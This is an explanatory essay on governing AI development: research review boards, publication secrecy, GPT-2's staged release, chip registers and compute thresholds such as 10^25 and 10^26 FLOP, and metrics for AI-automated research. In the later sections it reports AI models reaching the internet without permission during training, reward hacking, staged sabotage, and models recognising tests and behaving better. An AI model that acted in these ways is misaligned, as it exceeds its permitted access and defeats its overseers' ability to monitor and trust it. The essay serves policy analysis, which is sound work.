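*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) collected these proposals when most academics did not consider the danger serious. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks.

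Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox suggested copying the review boards that approve university experiments on people. Researchers would submit their plans, and the board would decide whether the work could lead to AGI. If so, the board could supervise the project, limit its funding, or ban it partly or completely. It would encourage safety research instead.

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, the American appeals judge Richard Posner proposed a law requiring scientists in every dangerous field to submit their projects to a federal catastrophic-risk board. The board would forbid any project that created an undue risk to human survival. Stone (2005) notes in *Anti-Prognostication* that Posner offered his remedies for discussion, not immediate action.

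Posner's favourite tool was cost-benefit analysis, which he applied to a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. A few people feared that its collisions might create a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that could destroy the Earth. Posner supposed that the collider was worth $400 million over its lifetime, after costs. He valued the loss of the Earth at $600 trillion and put the chance of it at 1 in 10 million a year. The expected loss was therefore $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years after discounting, so the collider should not run. But another assessment put the upper limit at 1 in 500 million a year, which reduces the expected loss to about $10 million, far less than the collider's value. A board for AI would have even less basis for its estimates, since physicists could at least calculate limits for the strangelet risk.

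In *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law*, Wilson (2013) proposed a treaty covering AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology. Laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous work would register and give notice of certain projects. A body of scientists, lawyers, officials and members of the public would judge whether there were "reasonable grounds for concern". If so, every member state would have to regulate the research or prohibit it pending further study of the risk. A smaller panel would oversee publications. It could make authors cut sensitive details but could not suppress a whole paper.

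Wilson had in mind a recent case from 2011, when an American advisory board asked two teams not to publish the details of how they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. The board had no power to block publication. A few months later it dropped its objection after seeing revised versions, and both papers were published in 2012.

All these schemes need some way to tell dangerous AI research from the rest. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt's objection that nobody has found a clear line between AGI and narrower AI, and warn that rules may achieve little if developers regard them as a nuisance and obey only their literal wording. On balance they favour regulation, because they consider an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, but they don't claim to know what kind of regulation would work.

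University ethics boards are of limited use as a model for reviewing AI research. They protect the people a scientist experiments on, and under American federal rules they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, which would be an AI board's main concern. In 2020 Stanford University tried something closer to what the movement wants. Researchers who applied for certain AI grants had to describe the risks to society and satisfy a panel before they got the money. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers who later answered questions about the process, 58 percent said it had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The panel mostly raised matters such as harm to minority groups and unrepresentative data, so the trial is better evidence that researchers will tolerate review than that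 reviewers can identify catastrophic risks.

### Bostrom on openness

Reviewing papers before publication makes sense only if publishing some of them does harm. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term because it would let more people use existing methods. He worried about the last stage of a race to build superintelligence, where the effect of openness depends on what developers share.

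| What developers share | Good effects | Bad effects |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific results and source code | Wider use of AI; less chance that a small group monopolises it | A closer race, in which the leader can't afford to pause |
| Data | Much the same as for code | Much the same, plus loss of privacy |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Outsiders can find mistakes and contribute solutions | Few, unless they give away too much else |
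| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Possibly a more intense race |
| Goals and governance | Rivals trust each other more and feel less pressure to cut corners | Few |

The argument about code and science concerns a developer who has a nearly finished system but needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. A developer with a long lead can take the six months. But if everybody has the same algorithms, many teams will be close behind, and probably at least one will go ahead without the controls. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In the 2017 journal version, Bostrom called this racing dynamic "a central concern".

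Publication also affects how many developers there are to watch. Bostrom gives a toy model in which building advanced AI takes k separate ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. If n researchers share everything with each other and get nothing from outside, their chance of finding all k ideas within y years is

(1 − e^(−r×n×y))^k

If r = 0.02 and y = 5, a group of ten is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed as a person working alone when only one idea is needed, and about 13,000 times as likely when five are needed. Secrecy therefore greatly favours large laboratories. When everybody publishes and only the last idea is missing, a small team has a realistic chance. People who fear a monopoly should welcome this, but inspectors would have many more teams to monitor.

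Bostrom bases his case for openness about safety on how developers deceive themselves. They find out fairly quickly if their system is less capable than they thought, because it fails at things. They get much less feedback about whether it is safe, so wishful thinking about safety can last longer and outsiders can do more to correct it. Anthropic was slow in 2026 to recognise that its own models had been reckless, which fits this argument well.

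His point about capabilities complicates the movement's case for monitoring. In one model he cites, developers who learn how close their rivals are take more risks, even if they learn nothing about how the rivals' systems work. A public register of everybody's progress could therefore make the race more dangerous. Giving the same information to a regulator in confidence would avoid some of this effect.

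In *Clopen AI*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) wanted to distinguish between kinds of technical information. She thought papers were less dangerous than code, because a reader often can't reproduce a system from its description. She also suggested publishing the code that defines an AI's objective, so that the public could check that objective, while withholding the code that pursues it. The first point was sound in 2016, but it is weaker now that AI systems write so much code. The second doesn't fit today's language models very well, since nobody writes their values as a few lines of code.

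Bostrom accepted that ideas published long before superintelligence would have spread anyway, so a developer might start open and close up later. But a developer who can close up at any time has not really promised to share anything. He mentioned that OpenAI, then newly founded, had openness "explicitly built into its brand identity", but three years later it was withholding a model.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text in passable English. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters (also called weights), the numbers a model learns in training. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and the training data and code. OpenAI said people might use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse, and described its decision as an experiment in how the field should handle such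 research.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages: a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November. Meanwhile, it gave four research institutions access and studied misuse and detection. Readers in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely higher than the August version's score. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's output about 95 percent of the time. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the versions already released.

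Some critics thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get publicity. Others complained that it had shut out academics, who couldn't afford to train such a model, but not governments or rich companies. In August, about six months after OpenAI withheld the full model, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy, which had taken about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to train.

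The critics seem to have been right that GPT-2 was fairly harmless, but OpenAI had less evidence in February than everyone had in November, and it used the delay to gather some. The episode shows that a developer can hold a model back for a while without much damage to research, but not whether a delay would prevent a disaster, because there was none to prevent. A frontier model now costs far more to train than GPT-2 did, so two graduates could not copy one so easily, though a rival company could.

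### Attackers and defenders

OpenAI's critics and defenders both borrowed arguments from computer security, where people have long debated what to do when someone finds a flaw in a program. The usual practice is to tell the maker privately, wait weeks or months for a fix, and then publish the flaw. Publication pressures the maker, warns users, and teaches other programmers to avoid the mistake. Attackers also learn of the flaw, but by then most users can protect themselves.

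Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers have adopted this conclusion too readily. Publishing research helps both people who want to misuse it and people who want to prevent the misuse, and either effect can be larger. The balance depends heavily on whether adequate defences are possible. It also depends on whether attackers would have discovered the same thing independently, in which case secrecy only keeps it from the defenders.

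Software is an unusually favourable case because a company can repair a flaw once and send the repair to millions of machines. If somebody publishes a method for imitating a person's voice well enough to fool the person's family, there is no equivalent repair. Families have to learn to distrust a familiar voice, which takes years and does harm of its own. A paper on detecting fake voices would be much safer to publish, although it could also help forgers test their work.

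A reviewer could therefore ask who gains most from each paper, what defenders could do with it, and how soon somebody else would find the result. These are better questions than whether a paper is "dangerous", but answering them involves a good deal of guessing. OpenAI, for example, probably overestimated the danger of GPT-2.

### Secrecy before AI

Physicists have tried both voluntary and compulsory secrecy. In 1940 Gregory Breit organised a committee to vet American papers on uranium fission before journals printed them. Szilard and Enrico Fermi held back their finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists gave up on graphite after a misleading measurement of their own and came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce. But a lack of publications can itself reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped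 publishing on fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin.

After the war, Congress made nuclear secrecy compulsory with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under the Act, information about how to design nuclear weapons or make their materials is "born secret", meaning secret from the moment anybody thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government file. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together without access to secret documents. The government dropped the case after about six months, when a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

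Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies and, if they ask, orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. About 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years, and an inventor who breaks one can go to prison for up to two years. The system depends on inventors applying for patents. An AI company can profit from a new training method by keeping it secret, so few of the most important methods would reach the patent office.

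Cryptography resembles AI more closely, since anybody with talent and a computer can work on it and both criminals and banks can use the results. In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had a secrecy order placed on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. The agency withdrew the order after protests. In 1981 a group of academics and officials agreed on a milder system, in which authors could send their papers to the NSA before publication and the agency could ask for changes. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Authors were free to ignore the NSA, and open research in cryptography flourished.

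Governments had mixed success keeping cryptography research secret. British government mathematicians invented public-key encryption, which now protects most internet traffic, in the early 1970s and kept it secret until 1997. American academics had reinvented it by 1977, so secrecy delayed its public discovery by only a few years. But the NSA probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking method, for well over a decade before outsiders published it.

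Nuclear secrecy had a great advantage over other kinds of secrecy, because an enemy who learned how a bomb worked still needed uranium or plutonium. It also covered a narrow subject. Bostrom points out that basic AI research aims at general solutions, which are useful for both medicine and weapons, so an AI version of "born secret" would cover a large part of computer science. A review limited to a few kinds of result, such as methods for removing a model's safeguards, would be easier to defend.

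### What researchers want and companies do

In autumn 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences. Fifty-nine percent agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it. Eighty-four percent said researchers should always share a general description of their methods, 74 percent said they should always share their results, and only 22 percent said they should always share the trained model. Most of them therefore favored open science but not necessarily open models, which is close to Krakovna's position.

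Only about one in six of the people invited responded, and those who care about ethics may have been more likely to respond. Also, the question was about institutions checking their own work, and someone could approve of that but still object to a government board with the power to forbid a paper.

The conferences have since tried a mild form of review. In 2020 the largest, NeurIPS, required authors to discuss the effects of their work on society, and sent a few papers to ethics reviewers. It rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. But the reviewers saw a paper only after the research was finished, and many papers were already online by then.

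Companies have become more secretive for their own reasons. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. That December, AI companies averaged about 40 out of 100 on a Stanford-led index of how much they disclose, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had changed some of the questions.

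In 2026 the leading American companies mostly sell access to models whose weights they keep private, but they publish some safety research, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on the break-ins. This is roughly the mix of openness about safety and secrecy about methods that Bostrom recommended, though the companies probably arrived at it because methods are worth money. A board that reviewed only papers would now miss most of the research that the movement fears, since nobody intends to publish it. To see it, reviewers would need the companies' internal plans.

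### The argument for openness

The main objection to reviewing research is that secrecy makes everybody less safe. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made this case in "The Weapon of Openness" (1989), whose title comes from Niels Bohr's remark that secrecy is the best weapon of a dictatorship, but openness should be the best weapon of a democracy. Openness gives information to enemies, but Kantrowitz thought a society gains more from it in the long run than its enemies do.

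Kantrowitz reasoned that outside experts can't point out a secret project's mistakes, and insiders who notice them can't appeal to anybody else. Disputes therefore go to whoever has the most influence rather than the best evidence. Officials can hide waste and failure, and over the years they get used to doing so. Kantrowitz allowed that secrecy can work for a short time. He thought the Manhattan Project succeeded because its scientists brought the habits of open science with them and the war ended before they lost those habits.

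This is plausible, but he gave few examples. The NSA and many weapons manufacturers have worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse, and private companies routinely develop good products in secret. Still, his argument applies to review boards. A panel that met in secret to decide which papers were too dangerous could make bad decisions for years before anybody outside found out.

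In July 2026 a much larger group took up the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft were leading a coalition of technology companies that wanted American policymakers to promote open-weight models, which anybody can download, modify and run. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined the following weekend, though both mostly offer closed models, and that Anthropic did not. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

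Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a model once they release it and modified versions are hard to trace. The signers reply that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need equally capable models. They add that closed models can also be stolen or misused, or can fail without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, many more people can look for faults and develop safeguards. The signers compare this to open-source software, which they say showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity.

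The signers had better evidence for one of these claims than they used. The break-in at Hugging Face, one of the signers, involved a closed OpenAI model that no outsider could have examined.

However, Shevlane and Dafoe warn against this comparison with software. A programmer can read open-source code and see what it does, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights this way. Testers can still learn a lot by experimenting on an open model, but if they find a dangerous fault, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Defenders may also get what they need from a closed model if its developer gives them special access, as OpenAI did for its four partners during the GPT-2 release.

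The signers' interests deserve some suspicion too. Nvidia sells the chips that people would use to run open models, and the letter doesn't commit any of the signers to releasing anything. That doesn't make their arguments wrong. Openness has large benefits for models well below the frontier, whose abilities are already widely available, and a review of those models would probably achieve little.

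Kantrowitz defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions", which suggests a way to decide what should be published. Voters and legislators deciding how to govern AI need to know what the strongest models can do, how they have misbehaved, and what their makers plan to build next, but they don't need a copy of the weights. By this definition, a company violates openness more by withholding its safety tests than by withholding its model. A review board should also have to publish its decisions and reasons, even when it can't publish the paper.

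## Tracking chips and large training runs

A company can keep a training method secret for years, but it can't easily hide 100,000 AI chips, which, with their servers and cooling, draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. This is the main reason the movement turned from monitoring papers to monitoring hardware. The 2023 pause letter called for governments to track large pools of computing power, and most later monitoring proposals start with the chips.

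Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) explains why hardware is easier to govern than software. Anybody can copy software for almost nothing, alter it, or send it abroad in seconds. AI chips are scarce and expensive, and officials can count them. Aguirre compares large quantities of compute to enriched uranium. Very few firms make the chips. ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that etch them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the vast majority, and a few companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design them. A government could therefore use a handful of sales ledgers to learn where most AI chips went.

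Smugglers still evade chip controls. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips in 2023, but also that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies.

### Registers, locations and cloud accounts

A chip register would work much like a register of cars. The maker records each chip's serial number and first buyer, and every later owner reports selling, moving or scrapping it. Inspectors visit data centres and compare the chips in the racks with the list. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 5 percent of an owner's chips are missing and inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random, the chance that they pick at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. The chance is about the same whether the owner has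 2,000 chips or 200,000. The register is much less help with chips that makers sold before it began.

Location checks would let inspectors do part of their work remotely. In the version Aguirre describes, each chip holds a secret key for signing messages. A station at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip is at most c × t / 2 away, where c is the speed of light. If a station in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is less than 750 kilometres away, so it might be in Malaysia, but it can't be in China. Someone trying to cheat could delay the reply, which would make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't speed it up. A smuggler would have to extract the key, which is hard, or keep the chip offline, in which case the authorities would know that something was wrong but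 not where the chip was.

American legislators have taken up this idea mainly to stop smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to make location checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips, according to Legis1. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the methods the draft allows: inspections, statements from companies, or signals from the chips themselves. The Center for AI Safety argues that without such checks, officials must either restrict exports broadly, which sends buyers to Chinese suppliers, or allow more exports and more smuggling.

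In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "of course we can do this". Nvidia did not comment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

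By July the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills likely to join the Senate's annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence package. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval they needed. Congress had not yet voted on the package. If the act passes, it will cover only exported chips, so it will not provide any information about the American data centres where companies train most frontier models.

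A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it, since a customer in one country can rent chips in another. Checks on cloud customers would copy the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. A rule that the Biden administration proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The administration left office a year later without finalizing it.

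A cloud company could do much of this without reading its customers' data, because its bills already show how many chips each customer rented and for how long. Someone who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly twice that with coarser, 8-bit arithmetic, which is too few to train a model that needs 10^25. But a customer could split the work among several providers under different names. Google and Microsoft would also be checking themselves, because they own both clouds and AI laboratories.

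### Counting the operations in a run

Governments can also ask developers to report any training run above a certain size. The usual estimate of a run's size is

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training therefore took an estimated 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

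The hardware provides a second estimate. Meta reported using about 30.8 million H100-hours, which at full speed would have been 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The chips therefore ran at about 34 percent of their peak, which is normal for a large run. If Meta had declared only a tenth of the FLOP it used, the chips would have appeared to run at about 3 percent of peak, and an inspector with access to the chip records would have questioned the declared figure.

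Modern training methods make compute harder to count. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so only those count. After a model has learned from text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The formula leaves out the compute used to generate those attempts. A developer can also "distil" a large model by training a small one on its output. Aguirre would close this loophole by counting the large model's training as part of the small one's total, but he would leave out trial runs that people had looked at and discarded.

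### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Training compute that triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect in January 2027 |
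| Aguirre's proposal | Registration above 10^25 FLOP, prohibition above 10^27 | Not law |

The 2023 order required companies to report large training runs at the planning stage. It also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 FLOP a second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office, and the United States has had no general federal threshold since.

The European threshold is the most flexible of the three. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its provider. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model if its abilities or number of users justify it. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. California's legislature would have to amend its law to do the same, although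 a state department must recommend updates every year. California and New York put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. None of the three laws forbids a training run merely because it is large.

Aguirre's proposal would forbid training runs above 10^27 FLOP and cap the computation used to run a system at 10^20 FLOP a second. The American government would begin by asking companies to halt any run above these limits, and within about a year would require them to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Clusters capable of more than 10^18 FLOP a second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The United States, China and the other countries with advanced chip factories would then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, with the power to raise or lower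 the caps.

The training cap was generous, at 26 times the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1. Running at 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach it. Aguirre says that only a few large companies would have to cooperate and that the governor could work from usage figures without seeing anyone's data or models. But a governor who can withhold permission does more than monitor, since the feature that reports a chip's activity could also switch the chip off.

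### What sixteen chips can do

Some proposals set much lower thresholds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, for example, uses figures of 16 H100-equivalents, 10^22 FLOP and 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers and cost about half a million dollars. At 40 percent use they perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP a second

At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes about 18 days and 10^24 takes about five years. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, needed roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the same two servers could train a copy in about a year and a half. A limit of 16 unregistered chips would stop almost nobody from making a small model, but it would make a 10^24 run too slow to be worth attempting in secret.

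This protection weakens as algorithms improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year. Their later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated the gain at about sixfold a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10^24 run shrinks to in five years | Time on sixteen H100s |
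|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 10^24 / 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^21 | About a week |
| Sixfold | 10^24 / 6^5 ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 | Under six hours |

A regulator could keep lowering the limits. However, after five years of threefold annual progress, keeping the original five-year delay would mean limiting unregistered hardware to about 0.07 of an H100, less than a good gaming PC has. Aguirre concedes this problem. He cites figures showing that the compute needed for image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year, and says that if the most capable systems followed the same trend, a limit on compute would not be useful for very long.

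The table probably overstates how fast a low threshold becomes outdated. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture of experts makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP, but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. Progress measured on frontier models may therefore not carry over to someone training on two servers. However, that person could download an open-weight model and train it further instead of starting from nothing.

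### Hooker's criticism

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. Better data and distillation make small models more capable. So do methods that take effect after training, such as letting a model reason for longer or use tools, which add little or nothing to the training compute.

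Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula above. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released the next year, used about a fifth as much but scored higher on a widely used public leaderboard. A regulator who ranked the two by compute would have been more concerned about the lower-scoring model. Hooker also complained that governments had not explained why they chose thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26. If they insisted on thresholds, she wanted them to be adjusted as the field changed and combined with other measures of risk.

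Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that compute is a crude measure of risk, but argued that it works as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it against the hardware, and it costs almost nothing to calculate. Among models of the same generation, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. In their view, a regulator should look more closely at a model that crosses a threshold, and tests of the model should determine which precautions it needs.

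This answers much of Hooker's criticism, since a filter can be useful even if it flags some harmless models. But it must not miss many dangerous ones, and in 2024 nobody outside the companies could tell how many it would miss.

### Kaplan's figures

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it bad news for international agreements that rely on watching large clusters.

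Kaplan attributes recent gains in capability mostly to algorithmic progress. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in a single run, even if it put no limits on the speed of its own research. If so, Aguirre's training cap, which is ten times higher, would not hold back the leading companies.

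The laws in California and New York still have some use. California's applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above 10^26 FLOP, and a commenter on backslashN's post notes that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed that. But a company can be subject to the law while most of its models are not. For instance, California requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model, but a very capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't legally count as one.

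IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said the 10^26 threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. He also said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. Anybody can use the formula for training compute, but Anthropic doesn't publish the parameter and token counts it requires. This is a good argument for compulsory reports, wherever the threshold is set.

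Other people think 10^25 is too low. In October the venture capitalist David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill by Anthropic that used this figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point, because a 10^25 run costs about $14 million (7 million H100-hours at 40 percent use and $2 an hour), which a well-funded start-up can afford. A revenue test like California's would exempt most start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

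### Measuring something else

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed in November that laboratories pace themselves by pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so a lower number is better. Pachocki suggested shared limits that a laboratory would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

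Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms, but Kaplan objects that it misses everything a model learns in later training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its reasoning model o3 had 0.902, yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to over 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also cites METR's finding that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, without a similar acceleration in capability.

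Loss would also be easy to manipulate. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that a developer could make its loss look worse by changing the last phase of pretraining, and customers wouldn't notice because reinforcement learning would make up the difference. Making a model look less capable is harder, since the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about it.

Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach models to earn rewards in unintended ways. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, had the worst score for misaligned behaviour (3.19), and the largest, Fable 5.2, had the best (2.67). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would.

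He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and the share of the company's research done by AI. These are better guides to danger than compute, but most of them are available later. A developer can estimate compute before a run begins and measure loss during it, but can test capabilities only once there is a working model. OpenAI's research models were reaching the internet without permission while still in training. A threshold of 10^25 therefore still seems worth having as an early and very rough warning, provided that regulators can also choose to scrutinize smaller models, as the European Commission can.

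Kaplan's figures weaken the case for tracking chips less than they weaken the case for tracking single training runs. He still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories also need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. A company that never uses more than 10^26 operations in one training run may still own hundreds of thousands of chips, and a register would show them.

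In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing, including the purpose of each job, and publish the totals. In their example, a company that uses 66 percent of its compute to make AI more capable would cut this to 20 percent under an agreement to slow down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a breakdown of the company's compute use.

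Dean and Larsen admit that simple logs would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think tougher audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. A company with a million H100-equivalents at 40 percent use performs about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP a year, so if the error is a share of that total, the company could hide seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

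## Reporting and inspection inside AI companies

A chip register could show that a company owned 300,000 chips, and the company's logs could show that half of them were running research jobs. But neither would show that one of the models doing the research had been accessing the internet without permission. That kind of information has to come from the company, an inspector it lets in, or an employee who decides to talk.

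Outsiders would want to know what the models can do. Companies already publish many test results, but the tests become too easy as models improve. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, scored so well on all of Anthropic's cyber tests that they could no longer measure any improvement.

They would also want to know what the company uses its models for. A badly behaved model that summarises meetings can't do much damage, but one that writes training code for its successor might damage the successor. Reports of serious incidents would show how models behave in practice. Details of the company's security would help them judge whether a thief could copy a model's weights and run it without safeguards. And if they knew how much of the company's research is already done by AI, they would have some warning of an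 acceleration.

### Measuring automated research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for this last question and for its effects on oversight. They are interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap because AI produces more work than people can check. It could also narrow the gap, because AI keeps detailed logs and can help check the work.

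| Metric | What the company or a tester records | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research tests | AI's scores on tasks such as reproducing a paper | Real research is longer and messier |
| Team comparisons | Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Much depends on how skilled the people are |
| Staged sabotage | Share of attempts that monitors catch when testers tell an AI to sabotage research | An AI acting unprompted may behave differently |
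| Misalignment tests | How often models cheat or deceive | Models may notice that they are in a test |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Better data or larger runs can also cause it |
| Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI speeds them up | People misjudge their own productivity |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Staff may play down AI's part |
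| Researchers' time | Share of time spent on each activity | Time is a poor guide to effort |
| Defects | Share of AI's work that turns out to be faulty, by level of review | Companies may define a defect differently |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Nobody counts the attempts that nobody notices |
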